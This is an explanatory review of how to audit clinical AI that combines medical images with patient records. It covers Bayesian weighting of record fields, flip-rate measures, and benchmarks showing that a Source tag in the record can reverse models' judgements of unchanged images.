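# Auditing Clinical AI That Combines Medical Images with Patient Records

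## Testing clinical AI that reads both images and patient records

Clinical AI systems that interpret medical images (radiographs, scans or photographs) increasingly also receive data from the patient's record. Such systems are multimodal, meaning they take more than one kind of input, and they return a single output such as a diagnosis, a risk score or a draft report. Testing a multimodal system means checking how it handles each input and how it combines them, but most established methods check only how it handles the image.

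*Beyond Visual Forensics* (Chiu, Chung and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, showed models authentic chest radiographs, each with a short patient record, and asked whether the image was real or AI-made. MedGemma-27B, a medical model from Google, correctly labelled 97.6% of them as real. The researchers then added a Source field to each record stating that an AI tool had edited the image. The share labelled real fell to 0.0%, although the images had not changed.

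The task was to spot forgeries, not diagnose disease, and the researchers worded the field as strongly as they could. Whether a reader should consider such a field at all is a separate question. But most of the models also did well on authentic images with no record attached, so an image-only test, which leaves out the record, would not have revealed the problem. Chiu and colleagues call the effect a text-induced decision shift, meaning that the model's judgement of an unchanged image shifts when only the accompanying record changes.

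### What reaches the model besides the pixels

Some of the extra data is stored in the image file itself. Hospitals store most radiology images in the DICOM format, which has header fields for the patient's name, identifier, birth date and sex, and for the scanner's manufacturer, the institution and the view. Provenance fields record where an image came from or how it was processed. The rest of the extra data comes from the health record and includes age, vital signs, laboratory values, diagnosis codes, the referral note and earlier radiology reports. Data in named fields make up the structured record, as opposed to free text.

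These items vary widely in their value as evidence. A raised white cell count is relevant to whether a shadow in the lung is an infection, while the scanner's manufacturer mostly isn't. A diagnosis code that a clerk entered after the scan may already state the diagnosis the AI is being tested on.

Most systems use one of two designs. In the first, a vision-language model (VLM) reads images and text and answers in text, with the record fields written into its prompt. The model splits the image and text into small units called tokens and puts them in one sequence. *Early Intervention for VFM-based Multimodal Medical Image Classification* (2026) classes this as a form of early fusion and notes that it depends on vast amounts of paired training data, which medicine usually lacks.

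The other design is the fusion model. One network turns the image into a list of numbers (an encoding), a second does the same for the record, and a further step combines the two encodings into one score. *Equitable Electronic Health Record Prediction with FAME* (2025) calls this joint fusion; others call it intermediate fusion. Early fusion instead merges the data before they enter the main model. *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026) gives the example of a classifier for enlarged hearts that takes a single table containing measurements from the image alongside vital signs and laboratory values from intensive care. Late fusion trains a separate model for each input and combines their predictions by averaging or voting.

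The design determines how much an auditor can see. Take late fusion by weighted average:

score = w × (image prediction) + (1 − w) × (record prediction)

Suppose w is 0.5, the image model predicts disease with 0.70, and a corrected laboratory value moves the record model from 0.60 to 0.10. The combined score drops from 0.65 to 0.40, which changes the answer if the cut-off is 0.5. The image prediction is still 0.70, and anyone can calculate what the record contributed. That contribution is harder to isolate in joint fusion, because the combining step can make the effect of a laboratory value depend on the image. A VLM passes the record and image through the same layers, so a changed field can alter the model's description of the image as well as its conclusion.

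The point at which a system combines the image with record data to reach one output is the image-record interface.

### Terms and measures

In this field, an audit is a structured search for the ways a system can fail at a particular clinical task and the consequences of those failures. The standard account, *The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022), defines an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output. It also counts a correct output as an error if the system clearly reached it by a flawed method, because the same method will produce wrong answers later. By that definition, a model that names the right disease by copying it from the referral note has made an error. A failure mode is a tendency to make such errors under certain conditions.

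Robustness generally means that a model's predictions stay consistent when the data shift, as in *Robustness tests for biomedical foundation models should tailor to specifications* (Xian, Baker and colleagues, 2025). *A scoping review of robustness concepts for machine learning in healthcare* (Balendran, Beji and colleagues, 2025) sorted 274 publications and identified eight kinds of robustness, including robustness to noisy inputs, missing data, wrong training labels, new hospitals and deliberate attacks. A model can be robust to one of these but not to another, so a claim of robustness needs to specify what the model is robust to.

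Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the model labels as diseased. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it labels as healthy. Balanced accuracy is the average of the two, and it is used because plain accuracy misleads when one group is much larger. If 50 of 1,000 radiographs show disease, a model that labels every radiograph as healthy is 95% accurate. Its sensitivity is 0%, its specificity is 100%, and its balanced accuracy is 50%, the expected score for random guessing.

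None of these measures follows individual cases across a change of input. For that there is the harmful flip rate, which some papers call the negative flip rate:

harmful flip rate = (cases correct at baseline and wrong after the change) ÷ (cases correct at baseline)

Suppose a model gets 160 of 200 cases right. The auditor changes one record field, and the model now gets 40 of those 160 wrong and 30 of the other 40 right. Accuracy falls from 80% to 75%, which looks tolerable, but the harmful flip rate is 40 out of 160, or 25%.

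The flip rate is unstable when the model gets few cases right at baseline (three flips out of five is 60%) and undefined when it gets none right. Some models also give different answers to the same input, so part of the flip rate may be due to chance. A repeat control, which runs the identical input again, measures how large that part is.

### How image-only testing works

Liu and colleagues adapted their audit from a general scheme for auditing algorithms and kept its five stages. The auditor first writes down the system's intended use and intended effect on care (scoping), then lists what could go wrong and ranks each risk by severity, frequency and the chance of catching it in time (mapping). The auditor then collects datasets, model documentation and earlier evaluations, tests the system, and finally decides whether to keep it, restrict it, add human checks or withdraw it. The auditor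 rarely needs the model's code, since submitting new cases and reading the outputs gives most of the benefit. This matters for hospitals that buy a system from a vendor.

Error analysis, the least formal of the tests, involves looking through the cases the model got wrong to find what they have in common. In an audit of a hip fracture detector, the overall error rate was 2.5%, but hips with abnormal bones or joints, such as those caused by Paget's disease, often appeared among the errors. The auditors then labelled every such hip in the dataset and found an error rate of 50% among them.

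In subgroup testing, the auditor names groups in advance by age, sex or ethnicity, by hospital, or by some feature of the task, and tests the model on each. Liu and colleagues reproduce a well-known example, a model for detecting pneumothorax (air around the lung that makes it collapse). Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one, was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 on images with a chest drain, the tube that doctors insert to treat the condition, and 0.77 on images without one. The model had partly learned to find the tube. A cue like this, which predicts the label in the test data but is not the evidence the task calls for, is called a shortcut. It made the model perform worst on the untreated patients, who most needed the diagnosis. Because subgroups are small and numerous, Liu and colleagues treat such findings as leads that need confirmation in a larger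 sample.

To find out how a model will perform at a new hospital, an auditor can test it on that hospital's images or simulate how those images might differ. Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI*, automated the simulation. Their tool, ModelAuditor, is a language-model agent that prompts the user for details about the clinic, picks metrics, and chooses from 22 kinds of image change, such as brightness, blur, rotation and file compression. It then runs the model on the altered images and writes a report. An audit takes under ten minutes and costs about 50 cents.

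Kuhn and Buettner tested ModelAuditor on a prize-level melanoma classifier intended for smartphone photographs from rural clinics. A modest change in brightness cut sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. At that level the classifier misses 53 of every 100 melanomas, so the tool's plain-language summary, "every third melanoma", understated the problem. When they ran the classifier on real photographs from other hospitals, the AUC fell by more than 15%, in line with the tool's forecast. In a second trial, they trained models on tissue slides from some hospitals and tested them on slides from another. The AUC fell by 7% on average. Retraining with the variations that ModelAuditor recommended recovered up to 15% of that loss, which is useful but leaves most of the loss in place. Kuhn and Buettner also warn that no catalogue of simulated changes is exhaustive. They describe the framework as "currently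 vision-only", so models that combine images with text would need new metrics and new kinds of simulated change.

Cheng, Ong and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the robustness of vision-language models to medical image artefacts*, tested models on images with artefacts, the distortions that come from patient movement or faulty equipment. They took 200 images each of brain MRI, retinal scans (OCT) and chest X-rays, half of them normal. They added five artefacts (noise, motion, uneven brightness, cropping and rotation) in a weak form that left the image readable and a strong form that ruined it. The model should still answer correctly when the artefact is weak and report that the image is unusable when it is strong.

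Average accuracy on the clean images was already mediocre, at 0.645 for MRI, 0.602 for OCT and 0.604 for X-ray. Weak artefacts lowered it by 3.3%, 9.1% and 10.5% respectively, in relative terms. The drop was much larger for some combinations of model and artefact. BiomedCLIP, the best model on clean X-rays, fell from 0.760 to 0.466 when the images had some noise. The models flagged strong artefacts in fewer than one case in five. Cropping the MRI scans, however, raised one model's accuracy by 13%, probably because it removed empty background.

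Some of these figures are hard to interpret because Cheng and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as a wrong answer, and GPT-4o refused more often when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. On X-rays with motion artefacts, its sensitivity was 0.809 under one prompt and 0.331 under another. The models date from 2023 to 2025 and newer ones have replaced most of them, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems. The design of the test is still sound. The test is purely visual, since each model got only an image and a question, and the public datasets behind the three main image sets do not give the patients' age and sex.

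### What image-only tests leave unexamined

The system's output can depend on both the image and the patient record. An image-only test omits the record, which the system will receive when the hospital uses it. Image-only results therefore cannot establish how the system will behave in the hospital, no matter how many an auditor collects.

High accuracy on test images paired with their real records doesn't show that a model uses both. In ordinary data the record and the image mostly agree, so a model that ignored the image and repeated the diagnosis in the referral note would score well. Only a test that separates the two inputs can detect reliance on just one.

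A related gap in testing is conflict between the image and the record. For example, an earlier report may describe a clear chest while today's radiograph shows a mass, or the record may list a fracture in the left wrist while the image shows it in the right. Such cases are rare in test sets, but they are where the answer depends on how the model weighs the two inputs.

Inputs can also be missing, for example because laboratory results are not back yet or a new patient has no history. A fusion model usually needs a number in place of a missing value, and the system's developers choose that number. When the whole image or the whole record is unavailable, it is called a missing modality.

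Finally, the image and the record may come from different patients. Both are valid and only their pairing is wrong, so checking either one alone finds no error.

A hospital that runs an image-only model as a filter before bringing in the record still seems to need to test the joint decision, because the filter only changes which cases reach it. Chiu and colleagues argue that the filter will make errors too and that many workflows need a joint decision anyway. In *CoDA*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) lowered the accuracy of medical VLMs with plausible changes to image acquisition, display and export. They likewise hold that safe use depends on the whole image-language interface, not on visual robustness alone.

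Little published testing covers clinical AI that reads both images and patient records. In their review, Balendran and colleagues counted 526 combinations of medical field, data type, model type and robustness concept, of which 167 involved images and 14 involved multimodal data. One multimodal study discussed the loss of an entire modality. Xian and colleagues looked at about 50 large biomedical models and found no robustness assessment of any kind for 31.4% of them. Their sample test plan for an assistant that writes MRI reports has ten items, including scanner vendors, common artefacts and typing errors in the prompt. None covers a patient record that contradicts the scan, although elsewhere in the article they mention tests that feed a model a false patient history.

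The phrase "image-record interface" comes from Chiu and colleagues, whose paper is part of MICCAI 2026, a conference on medical image computing. Auditing this interface draws on much older research on missing data and on earlier work that found general-purpose VLMs following the text even when the image clearly contradicted it. In 2022, Liu and colleagues described adversarial testing in medicine as a kind of counterfactual reasoning, in which the auditor alters an input and observes what the model does. Their example was a COVID-19 detector that could be misled by side markers on the radiograph. A paired test applies this idea to both inputs by running one case twice and changing only the image or only the record between runs, so that the auditor can trace a changed answer to the input that changed.

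## How a correct reader should respond when the record changes

A paired test can trace a changed answer to a record field, but it can't show on its own that the change was a mistake. Doctors order blood tests because the results might change how they interpret a scan, so a model should sometimes change its diagnosis when the record changes. To judge a changed answer, an auditor needs to know whether a correct reader would have changed it too, in which direction and by how much.

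### Bayes' rule with an image and a record

An ideal reader follows Bayes' rule. The record sets the probability of disease before the reader looks at the image (the prior), and the image finding then raises or lowers that probability. How strongly depends on the finding's likelihood ratio, which *Likelihood ratios*, an introduction for clinicians, defines as the probability of a result in a patient with the disease divided by the probability of the same result in a person without it. If a certain shadow appears on the radiographs of 60% of patients with pneumonia and 15% of patients without it, its likelihood ratio is 4.

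The rule is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't. *Diagnostic tests performance indices* gives it in this form:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose two patients have radiographs that show that same shadow. One has no fever and normal blood tests, and the record implies a prior of 5%. The prior odds are 0.05 ÷ 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 4 gives posterior odds of 0.21, or a probability of about 17%. The other patient has a fever, a cough and a raised white cell count, and the record implies a prior of 40%. The prior odds are 0.67 and the posterior odds are 2.67, which gives a probability of about 73%. A reader who answers "probably not pneumonia" for the first patient and "probably pneumonia" for the second is using the record correctly, although the image finding is identical.

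Multiplying is valid only when the image and the record are separate evidence, meaning that the record doesn't help predict the image finding either among patients who have the disease or among those who don't. Referral notes often break this condition. Suppose the low-risk patient's doctor saw the shadow on the radiograph and typed "suspected pneumonia" into the record. A reader who treats that note as fresh evidence may apply the factor of 4 twice and arrive at 46% instead of 17%. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) addresses the wider problem, in which a clinician's recorded action conveys a concern the clinician already had. Even if a model is fully transparent, knowing that it relies on such an entry doesn't show where the entry came from, so someone has to trace its source.

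### What the image shows and what the patient has

How a reader should respond to a change in the record depends on the question. The answer to "Is there a shadow in the left lung?" depends only on the image, so it should stay the same when the white cell count changes. To answer "Does this patient have pneumonia?", the reader should combine everything available, including the record.

The National Commission on Forensic Science's *Ensuring That Forensic Analysis Is Based Upon Task-Relevant Information*, a statement of views for American crime laboratories, makes a similar distinction. A fingerprint examiner may need to know what surface a print came from, because a curved surface distorts the print, but should not learn that the suspect confessed. A confession makes it more likely that the print is the suspect's, but not because of anything visible in the print. The technical appendix defines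 information as relevant to the analysis if it could help the examiner judge how probable the observed features are under either of the two competing hypotheses. The likelihood ratio is the ratio of these two probabilities, so the examiner may use whatever helps to estimate it and leaves the prior to police, prosecutors and jurors.

Chest radiographs have a close counterpart to the curved surface. Portable machines usually shoot from front to back, which makes the heart look larger than it is, so a stable reader should use the record's view field when answering "Is the heart enlarged?" The patient's history of high blood pressure should not change the answer, because it bears on the diagnosis and not on the width of the heart in the picture.

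Radiologists normally read with the clinical history at hand, whereas the Commission wants fingerprint examiners shielded from background information. Having the history made radiologists more accurate in some of the experiments reviewed in *The effect of clinical information on radiology reporting* and made no significant difference in others. *Influence of Prior Imaging Information on Diagnostic Accuracy for Focal Skeletal Processes* suggests a compromise in which the radiologist forms a view of the current scan before opening the earlier ones, then notes in the report if they changed that view.

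If a clinical AI system gives only one output, the auditor has to decide whether that output describes the image or draws a conclusion from the image and the record together. A draft report usually does both. Its description of the image should stay the same when the laboratory values change, but its conclusion may change.

### Three kinds of record field

The right response also depends on the field. *JevOut* (2026), a study of how added text diverts models' decisions, uses two kinds of test from CheckList, a testing scheme for language software. In an invariance test the answer should stay the same, and in a directional test it should change in a particular way. The choice of test depends on whether the added context changes the correct answer. Clinical records also contain fields that should be weighted by how far the reader can trust them, so it helps to sort fields into irrelevant, directional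 and trust-dependent ones.

Irrelevant fields should not matter to the question at all. Examples are the patient's name, the hospital identifier and, for most diagnoses, the scanner's manufacturer. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, turned this expectation into a definition. Let Z be the information that should have no influence, and let X(z) be the input as it would have been if Z had taken the value z and everything else had stayed fixed. A predictor f is counterfactually invariant to Z if

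f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′

A variable such as the scanner's manufacturer may influence much more than the header field that records it. If the scan had come from another manufacturer's machine, its pixels would differ slightly too. Rewriting the header therefore tests whether the model uses the header, but not whether it recognises the scanner from the image. Rewriting can also produce an impossible combination, such as a pregnancy scan with a record marked "male", and the model's response to that is hard to interpret.

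An auditor who can't create a sensible pair can use a weaker check that needs only ordinary data. Veitch and colleagues prove that when the label causes the features of the input, as a disease causes its appearance on a scan, the output of a model that is invariant to an attribute Z is independent of Z among cases with the same label. If Z is the make of scanner, the model's scores for patients with pneumonia should therefore have the same distribution on every make. A model can pass this check without being invariant, because the check compares groups rather than individual cases.

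A change in a directional field should move the answer in a known direction. For example, a higher white cell count should make infection more likely, other things being equal. A model may fail here by leaving its answer unchanged. *Do Clinical Models Change Treatment Decisions?* (2026) presents ClinPivot, a text-only benchmark in which the patient's circumstances change and the model has to switch treatment. Accuracy on ordinary medical questions did not reliably predict whether a model would switch. The benchmark takes its correct treatments from a database of biomedical relations rather than clinical guidelines, so it is better evidence of whether a model responds to changes than of whether it prescribes well.

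The size of the change in the model's answer also matters. *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) tests subtle, moderate and strong changes to the evidence to see whether a model's estimate of risk responds more to stronger evidence. It also adjusts for how far each estimate can move, since an estimate of 90% can rise by only 10 points but fall by 90. Bayes' rule gives a reason to adjust, since a likelihood ratio of 4 adds about 12 points to a prior of 5%, 33 points to a prior of 40% and 7 points to a prior of 90%. The logarithm of the odds (log-odds) rises by the same 1.4 each time, so log-odds are the better scale for comparing how much a field changed the answer in different patients.

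Trust-dependent fields include diagnosis codes, reports from another hospital, a colleague's opinion and provenance fields. A correct reader weights each one by how often such entries are right. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) compared language models' lists of possible diagnoses before and after the models received expert or adversarial input from a clinician. In simulations with GPT-4o on six cases, expert input raised the share of lists that included the correct diagnosis from 90% to 98% in one case, a difference that chance could explain. In the other five, the share was already 100%, so it could not rise. Clinician input can also do harm, as the title indicates, and a count of changed answers alone would not separate helpful changes from harmful ones.

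A field in the record can change category when the question changes. The scanner's manufacturer is irrelevant to pneumonia but may help explain an odd stripe across the image. Veitch and colleagues say that each analyst has to judge what counts as spurious for the specific problem.

Physicians can provide a check on that judgement. *Sense and Sensitivity* (2026) tested language models on triage, such as whether a patient can manage at home or needs to see a clinician. The researchers altered the presentation of each case, then repeated the analysis on only the cases where the majority of physicians made the same recommendation before and after. On these cases, the physicians' performance changed by 0.8 percentage points on average, while the models' still fell substantially. This test measures whether models change their recommendations when physicians don't, so the alteration doesn't have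 to be clinically irrelevant in some absolute sense.

### How far to trust a tag

A tag stating that AI edited the image is a trust-dependent field. Suppose that 1% of the images in an archive are AI-edited, that half of the edited images carry the tag, and that 1% of authentic images carry it by mistake. Out of 10,000 images, 100 are edited, and 50 of those have the tag. Of the 9,900 authentic images, 99 also have it. So 50 of the 149 tagged images are edited, and a tagged image has about a 34% chance of being edited if the pixels provide no evidence either way.

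The tag has a likelihood ratio of 50 (50% ÷ 1%), so it changes the odds that the image was edited from 1 to 99 to 50 to 99. This is strong evidence, since it raises the probability from 1% to 34%, and it would justify sending the image to a person for checking. But a reader forced to choose between "edited" and "authentic" should still choose "authentic". The tag alone would justify choosing "edited" only if its likelihood ratio exceeded 99, which here means a false tag on fewer than about 0.5% of authentic images. If the pixels show features that are ten times more common in authentic images than in edited ones, the probability drops from 34% to about 5%.

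MedGemma-27B's reversal in the test by Chiu and colleagues would therefore be defensible only if the Source field were nearly conclusive. That depends on the field's error rate, which a patient record doesn't normally include.

The correct answer depends on the archive as well as the tag. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus* notes that a diagnostic test's likelihood ratio is largely independent of how common the condition is. The factor of 50 should therefore carry over to another archive if its staff tag images in the same way. If 10% of that archive's images are edited, a tagged image has about an 85% probability of being edited, and "edited" becomes the better answer.

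DICOM's *Add Synthetic Data Flag* (2024) introduced a real tag of this type, an optional header field whose value, YES or NO, declares whether any of an image's content is artificial. The field is meant to prevent honest mix-ups, such as when a hospital stores artificial images for training or for testing equipment. The proposal says the flag won't stop anyone who inserts a fake image to misdirect a patient's care, because "such bad actors would ignore this flag". A YES is therefore fairly good evidence that an image contains artificial content, but a NO or a blank proves little. Other header fields don't help much, since a synthetic image may list the scanner model it imitates, and even an X-ray voltage, though no X-rays were used.

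DICOM also has one code for equipment that creates artificial data and another for equipment that processes an existing image, including software that applies an AI model. An authentic scan can therefore have accurate tags showing that AI software processed it. A model that treats any mention of AI as a sign of forgery will get these cases wrong.

### Why accuracy on matched data misleads

A model that copies the record is only as accurate as the record. Suppose the image always contains the correct answer, and a model that reads only the image gets it right in 90% of cases. At one hospital the record is right in 95% of cases, so the copying model scores 95%. At a second hospital the record is right in only 80% of cases, so the copying model scores 80%, while the image-only model still scores 90%. Anyone who chose between the models using the first hospital's figures would have picked the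 worse one for the second.

An auditor can tell the copier from the image reader by separately scoring the cases where the record is wrong. Among 1,000 cases at the first hospital, the record is wrong in only 50, so these cases barely affect the overall score. The copier gets none of them right, while the image reader gets about 45 right if its errors are unrelated to the record's.

Copying the record is rational at the first hospital, which may be why training so easily produces it. If the answer is yes or no, exactly one of the record and the image reader is right whenever they disagree. In 1,000 cases at the first hospital, the record is right in 95 disagreements and the image reader in 45, so someone who had only those two verdicts would do best to side with the record. At the second hospital the counts are 80 and 180, and siding with the image reader is better. A correct reader would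 know how reliable the local records are and adjust. A model that copies the record can't adjust, and neither can one that learned a fixed weighting from the first hospital's data.

Veitch and colleagues prove a more general result about such moves. They assume that the disease is equally common in both places and that the causal relations stay the same, so that only the incidental association between Z and the label changes. If the label causes the features, the invariant model with the lowest error on the training data is also the best invariant model at the new site. The result covers only comparisons among invariant models, so a model that uses a shortcut can still do better at some sites, as the copier did at the first hospital.

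The labels in a test set can further hide the problem. In *Creation and validation of a chest X-ray dataset with eye-tracking*, a radiologist read 1,083 chest radiographs without being told the reason for the examination, so that the interpretation would rest on the image alone. The radiologists who wrote the original reports for these images, which are in the widely used MIMIC-CXR database, had some of the patient's clinical information and may have discussed the case with the treating doctor. If a test set takes its labels from reports like these, the labels may partly reflect the record, and a model that copies the record will look better than it is.

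### Vision-language models compared with a Bayesian observer

Barua, Mahowald and Rudman (2026), in *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers*, examined how VLMs combine text with images. In a typical case, none of which were medical, they gave a model a photograph of a blue sky and a passage describing a grey one, and asked what colour the sky was. They counted neither answer as correct because they wanted to measure which input the model followed. They assembled 2,765 such conflicts from scanned documents, photographs and real-world scenes. They blurred the images and randomly replaced words in the passages, each at six levels including no change, and ran four open-weight models on all 36 combinations.

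For every case they measured the model's log-odds for the text's answer over the image's answer. They did this with the question alone, with the text added, with the image added and with both. The result for the question alone is the model's prior, π₀. Subtracting it from the two single-input results leaves e_T and e_V, the evidence that the text and the image each supply. Since multiplying odds is the same as adding log-odds, Bayes' rule predicts that the joint result is the sum of the three. The researchers allowed each input its own weight:

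joint log-odds = β_T × e_T + β_V × e_V + π₀

A calibrated observer has both weights equal to 1. A model whose two weights differ has a bias towards one input.

The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever input was clearer. Barua and colleagues set the weights using cases with at most one degraded input, then predicted new cases in which both were degraded. The formula explained 80% to 86% of the variation for three of the models and 69% for the fourth, Gemma3. A rule in which the model follows whichever input it is more confident about did much worse, and so did the formula with both weights fixed at 1. Making the text's weight depend on the image barely improved the predictions. The weights also held up when the researchers degraded the inputs in other ways, by blacking out pixels and making the passages vaguer.

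The bias varied by model. Qwen3.5 and GLM-4.6V gave text 0.56 to 0.68 times the weight they gave images. Gemma3 weighted the two roughly equally, with a text-to-image ratio of 0.96 to 1.27, and Qwen2.5-VL gave more weight to text, with a ratio of 1.06 to 1.45. Three larger models from the Qwen and Gemma families either weighted the two about equally or gave more weight to the image.

Even models that gave the image more weight often followed the text, because the undamaged passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the images. For Qwen3.5 on real-world scenes, the text evidence averaged 4.77 and the image evidence −1.65 (negative because it favours the other answer), with weights of 0.477 and 0.707 and a prior of −0.10. The formula gives 0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 − 0.10, or about 1.0, which is a 73% probability of the text's answer. With both weights at 1, the total would be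 about 3.0, or 95%, so in this average case the model deferred to the text less than a calibrated observer would have. Earlier researchers described VLMs as having "blind faith in text", and Barua and colleagues attribute much of that to passages that state the answer outright while the image needs interpreting.

The method applies to medicine better than the numerical results do. An auditor could run the same four conditions on clinical cases to find out whether an answer changed because the model treated one field as strong evidence or because it gives too much weight to text in general. This requires access to the model's answer probabilities, which a vendor may not provide. The probabilities also don't perfectly predict the answers users see. When the models reasoned freely before picking an option, their choice matched the measured preference in 75% to 82% of the cases where they chose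 consistently.

The size of the text's advantage would probably differ in a hospital. A referral note often names a diagnosis and a white cell count doesn't, so the ratio could vary widely between fields in the same record. The formula also treats text and image as independent evidence, which is less plausible when the person who wrote the note had already seen the scan. On scanned documents, mild blur was enough to switch Qwen3.5 from the image's answer to the text's. When a medical scan is poor, relying more on the record is sensible for a diagnosis, but if the question is what the scan shows, the correct answer may be that it is unreadable.

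"Calibrated" also has a narrow meaning in this work. The values e_T and e_V measure how much weight the model gives each input, whether or not the input deserves it. A model that treated every "AI-edited" tag as nearly conclusive would count as calibrated if the tag moved it equally with and without the image. To judge whether a tag deserves that much weight, an auditor needs the tagging error rates at the hospital where the system will run.

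## Experiments that change one record field and keep the image

*Beyond Visual Forensics*, published by Chiu and colleagues in June 2026, presents a benchmark in which models judge whether a medical image is authentic or synthetic. The tests come in pairs that differ only in the record's Source field. A longer version of the paper, *Text Over Image*, adds another test condition, confidence intervals and a proposed remedy. An insurer relying on such a judgement may pay a false claim if it trusts a forged scan, or delay a patient's treatment if it wrongly flags a genuine one.

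### How the test works

Each authentic image has a synthetic twin, an edited copy that shows a different diagnosis. The researchers drew the new diagnosis at random, with more weight on common ones. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro wrote the editing instructions, and the image editor Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image (Nano Banana) carried them out. Gemini-2.5-Pro then checked that the result showed the new diagnosis, had plausible anatomy and looked realistic. If an image failed, Gemini-2.5-Pro revised the instructions and the editor ran again, for up to five rounds. Clinicians reviewed every image that passed and kept only those they found plausible, realistic and consistent with the new diagnosis.

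Gemini-2.5-Pro was also one of the models tested. It had already approved every synthetic image as realistic, so the selection favoured images it can't detect. Its detection rate is therefore a poor guide to how well it would detect other forgeries.

The benchmark has 500 pairs of chest radiographs from NIH-CXR14 and 500 pairs of skin images from ISIC2019, both public datasets, and 200 pairs from PediCXR, a private collection of children's chest radiographs. Chiu and colleagues included the private set in case some models had seen the public images during training.

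The study tested 17 models. Five are medical VLMs (two sizes of MedGemma, two of Lingshu, and HuatuoGPT-Vision), and five are general models with public weights (two sizes of InternVL-3.5, two of Qwen3-VL, and Llama-3.2-Vision). Another five are commercial models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and three versions of Gemini). The last two, FakeVLM and FakeShield, specialise in detecting synthetic images, but not medical ones. Newer versions have replaced the commercial models, so the exact rates may not hold for current systems.

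Each model judged every image in five conditions:

| Condition | What the model received with the image |
|---|---|
| Image only | Nothing |
| Base record | Demographic data and the diagnosis |
| Hospital tag | Base record plus "Source: Hospital" |
| AI-preprocessed tag | Base record plus "Source: AI-preprocessed" |
| AI-edited tag | Base record plus a Source field naming Nano Banana as the editor |

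For a synthetic image, the base record lists the new diagnosis, so the diagnosis in the record always matches the disease in the image. Only the Source field can be wrong about the image.

The prompt instructed the model to examine five visual features (texture, noise, edges, anatomy and colour) and then look for contradictions, including any between the image and the record. The model then gave a final answer, meant to weigh all the evidence, and a visual verdict, meant to rest on the image alone. The main results use the final answer, and invalid outputs counted as wrong.

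### What the tags did

The AI-edited tag cut accuracy on authentic images by an average of 61.1 percentage points across all models and datasets. The average drop for each dataset was between 55.7 and 66.1 points. On the NIH radiographs, MedGemma-27B fell from 97.6% to 0.0%, and the smaller MedGemma-4B fell from 100.0% to 7.6%. The Gemini models fell to nearly zero, while FakeVLM was comparatively resistant.

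On synthetic images, the same tag raised the detection rate by 59.4 to 63.6 points. The tag was true in these cases, so "fake" was the correct answer. But the pixels were unchanged, so the gain came from the tag, not from better detection of forgeries.

The researchers attached the tag to both authentic and synthetic images, so it carried no information within the experiment. The losses on authentic images and the gains on synthetic ones almost cancel. Going by the averages, balanced accuracy changed by no more than about four points on any dataset. An auditor who pooled both kinds of image and reported a single accuracy figure would have noticed very little, although more than half of the individual answers had changed.

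The prompt included an instruction to weigh everything the model received, but no error rate for the tag. Treating an explicit statement of AI editing as nearly conclusive therefore relied on a questionable assumption about the tag, but it did not violate the instruction.

The AI-preprocessed tag is a fairer test of judgement than the AI-edited tag, because hospitals also use AI software to process authentic scans. It shifted answers in the same direction as the AI-edited tag, but by less. It raised the rate of "fake" answers to synthetic images on all three datasets. On authentic NIH radiographs, it lowered accuracy, and the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded zero. This is good evidence that even an ambiguous mention of AI can produce false alarms.

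The hospital tag had little effect on how models classified authentic images. On synthetic images, the average change in detection was close to zero for the two public datasets and slightly negative for PediCXR. Gemini-3-Flash, for example, detected 38 of the synthetic PediCXR images (19.0%) with the base record and 24 (12.0%) with the hospital tag. Many models already classified most synthetic images as authentic without the tag, so a tag suggesting authenticity could change few answers. The weak effect therefore doesn't show that models give little weight to hospital tags.

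Larger models were not consistently more robust. Qwen3-VL-32B collapsed on authentic images from all three datasets, while Qwen3-VL-8B was much more robust. In the InternVL-3.5 family, the 14B model was more robust than the 8B model on both chest datasets, and the two were similar on skin images. A hospital can't assume that test results for one model size apply to another, even within the same family.

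### High accuracy without visual skill

A model that calls every image authentic scores 100% on authentic images without examining any of them. Many models in the benchmark nearly did this. InternVL-3.5-14B detected 9.6% of the synthetic skin images from the image alone, but only 0.6% (3 out of 500) when it was also given the base record. Even if it had labelled every authentic image correctly, its balanced accuracy with the base record would have been 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

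Even the largest drops, such as the fall from 97.6% to 0.0%, may therefore involve little loss of visual judgement, because many models had little to begin with. They answered "authentic" by default, and the tag replaced that default with another answer. Relying more on other evidence is reasonable when the visual evidence is weak, so part of the fault lies in how poorly these models detect edits. To separate poor image reading from over-reliance on the tag, an auditor would have to look at models, or individual cases, in which the model can tell authentic and synthetic images apart without a tag.

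Synthetic medical images can contain detectable traces. In *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection*, Li, Xing and colleagues assembled 116,000 images, half of them AI-generated, and trained a detector called DSKI on part of the collection. They tested it on images alone. DSKI classified 91.6% of the test images correctly on average, and 83.4% of the X-rays. In a smaller blinded comparison, a radiologist got 72.3% right, a pathologist 74.1% and a gastroenterologist 68.5%, while DSKI scored between 89.8% and 95.8% on the same kinds of images.

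That comparison is weak evidence about doctors in general because it used one doctor per specialty and images of only 256 by 256 pixels. DSKI had also been trained on output from the same generators. Its accuracy was 86.6% on retinal images from a generator that was not in its training data. A detector like this doesn't use the record, so a false tag can't change its result.

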